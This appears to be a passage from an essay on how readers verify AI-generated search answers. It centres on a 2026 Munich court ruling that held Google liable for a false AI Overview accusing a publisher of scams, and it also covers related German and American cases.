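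In a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more correct answers. Do and colleagues found that highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to check and increased trust, though more trust is an improvement only if the highlighting is accurate.

A study of programmers tested a more practical kind of highlighting, which marked the code they were most likely to need to edit. The programmers finished their tasks faster with it and preferred it. Programmers can often test a doubtful line by running it, but someone who reads a highlighted date in an AI summary has to check it against another source.

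### Sources inside the answer

Links are meant to give readers another source to check. But they can also make people who never open them trust the answer more, even when the links are invented. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the AI more credible. Checking the sources helped people judge when they could rely on the AI, but they still sometimes relied on it too much.

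The interviewees explained why they might not click the links. One said she would skip the sources if she was in a rush, because reading them was extra work. Others had followed links to pages that didn't exist. The interviewees preferred a panel that opened within the answer and showed the exact passage behind a claim. Warren and colleagues cite a separate study of fact-checking in which people engaged more with evidence presented this way.

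Quoting the source below a summary seems promising because it removes most of the work of checking. If a summary of the invented Harbour Museum notice gives the admission price as £9, and the line below it reads "Admission costs £6", readers can see the error without clicking a link. The quotation wouldn't reveal errors in the notice itself, such as its misprinted opening year.

Checking can also lead readers to reject true statements if they dismiss every answer that its links don't fully support. In Oumi's second test, correct Overviews that lacked full support from their links outnumbered wrong Overviews by more than five to one. The unsupported part may be a minor detail, but readers can't easily tell whether it is.

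### The Munich case

In 2026, a German court considered whether users' ability to check an AI Overview excuses the company that displays it. The case concerned a Munich publishing house. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), someone searched on 20 January for the publisher's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested.

The AI Overview began with "yes", followed by claims that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and that the companies lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names to avoid identification. It also included advice not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, a similar search produced a different text with further accusations, including surprise invoices for "premium gold packages" after phone calls.

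Both Overviews cited a law firm's article warning about another business. The article didn't mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with the companies in question. A sworn statement confirmed that there was no connection.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On 10 February, a search still produced much the same accusations. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

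On 28 May, the Regional Court Munich I issued an injunction (case 26 O 869/26) that prohibits Google from repeating most of the accusations. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The court also ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs but awarded no damages.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

Under German case law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages must act once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews, because they automatically display information from third parties. It also argued that its text had a basis on the web, because customers had complained online about the publishers' subscriptions and service.

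The court rejected the comparison with a list of links. The Overview had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, given advice and, above all, included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI and was the only party with control over its algorithms. The customer reviews didn't help Google, because they expressed dissatisfaction with the service but didn't show that people had subscribed unknowingly.

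The earlier rule exists partly because nobody could use the web without search engines, and no search engine could vet every page in advance. The court found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews. People can find pages through ordinary results, and Google can compare its own text with the pages it used.

The judges also worried that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy, because they couldn't sue the law firm over an accusation its article didn't make. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a false but plausible accusation could stay online with nobody responsible for it.

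### Why the chance to check did not excuse Google

Google argued at the hearing that users could compare an AI Overview with its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I accepted that this might be true but held that it made no difference. German courts already hold newspapers responsible for false front-page headlines that make sense on their own, even if the article inside corrects them. The court reasoned that an AI Overview is also complete in itself and that readers normally have no reason to investigate further.

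The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. This is a good point against Google, which promotes Overviews as a way to save time. It is a weaker argument against links in general, because readers can still save time by checking them only for important questions.

The judgment doesn't settle whether a clear warning would have changed the result. The court found no sign in the Overview that its contents might be unreliable. TCI Law says the judgment leaves unclear whether Google's grey line about mistakes already appeared in January. PPC Land reported that Google had relied on a label identifying the text as AI-generated, but the court's summary of the defence includes only the links and what users generally know about AI.

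The ruling is also about who is responsible for a false statement, and it doesn't measure how often readers check. A company could be liable even if nine readers in ten checked the statement. But the court's assumption that most people have no reason to check is consistent with the browsing records.

### Google's response and the appeal

Google told The Decoder in June that Overviews, like traditional search results, can sometimes miss context or misinterpret pages, and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, which it had a month to do. TCI Law did not know whether Google had appealed, and no higher court decision appears to have been reported.

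The injunction is provisional, so full proceedings could still reach a different result. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, a policy tracker's entry on the case, lists the injunction as in force. The court in Aachen relied on the Munich reasoning in its order about the doctor, which came less than four weeks after he learned of the false claims, according to Pfitzer.

### Other courts and the American suits

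German courts have not treated every AI Overview as Google's own statement. On 1 June 2026, the Regional Court Berlin II decided a case about Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court did not consider this trademark use by Google. The text closely followed the ordinary results, and each statement had a matching link. The legal question was different from the one in Munich, but in both cases it mattered how far the AI text went beyond its sources.

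In an earlier case, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false Overview but ruled against the surgeons who had complained, because it didn't consider the text false when read in full. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* also cites rulings against AI providers in Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could issue a ruling that carries more weight than these.

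In the United States, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land reports that Google's AI had generated a false claim that an attorney general was suing the company. In October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for $15 million over false AI statements about him. As in the Munich case, the alleged errors were damaging claims about an identifiable company or person.

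The Munich publishers wanted the statements stopped and did not have to show that Google was at fault, but American defamation law generally requires some fault. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That standard is hard to apply to text that no employee read before it appeared. A general warning about mistakes could help a defendant argue that readers shouldn't have taken the statement as fact, but a plaintiff could use the same warning as evidence that the company knew about the risk.

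### What liability would change

If the Munich reasoning is upheld, a more prominent warning would be the cheapest response. TCI Law suggests placing one at the start of the Overview, although this might not reduce Google's liability. A better complaints process would help people in the publishers' position more. Pfitzer advises companies that offer AI answers to have a working procedure for checking and deleting false statements about people.

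Liability also gives companies a reason to compare a draft answer with its sources before showing it to users. In the Munich case, checking whether the law firm's article named the publisher could have revealed the problem. Companies might also make AI answers look more like search results, with short statements, a link for each and no advice. This would reduce errors the model adds, but not errors it copies from a page.

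The main objection is that companies would withhold useful answers. TCI Law points out that the safest course would be to have the AI say nothing negative about any company or person. Someone who asks whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt would then get no warning. A company falsely accused of fraud can sue Google, but a person who loses money because Google gave no warning probably can't, which could make Google too cautious.

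The objection is serious, but the Munich case is somewhat reassuring. By the time of the judgment, Google had corrected its answer and still showed an Overview for searches about the publisher. The new Overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. When a company does withhold an Overview, readers can still see the ordinary results, including any warnings from consumer groups or lawyers.

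LG München I left open whether a company might have to check an AI answer only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. If the duty began only with a complaint, Google could keep answering questions about scams as long as it investigated complaints properly. But a false answer would stay up until its subject found it, and someone who never searches for their own name might never find it.

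Defamation law also protects the people an answer describes, who are often not the people it misleads. The wrong date for snipe season damaged nobody's reputation, so the Alaskan hunter who relied on it would have no defamation claim. A patient who misreads a liver test because an AI Overview gave the wrong normal range would have no defamation claim either.
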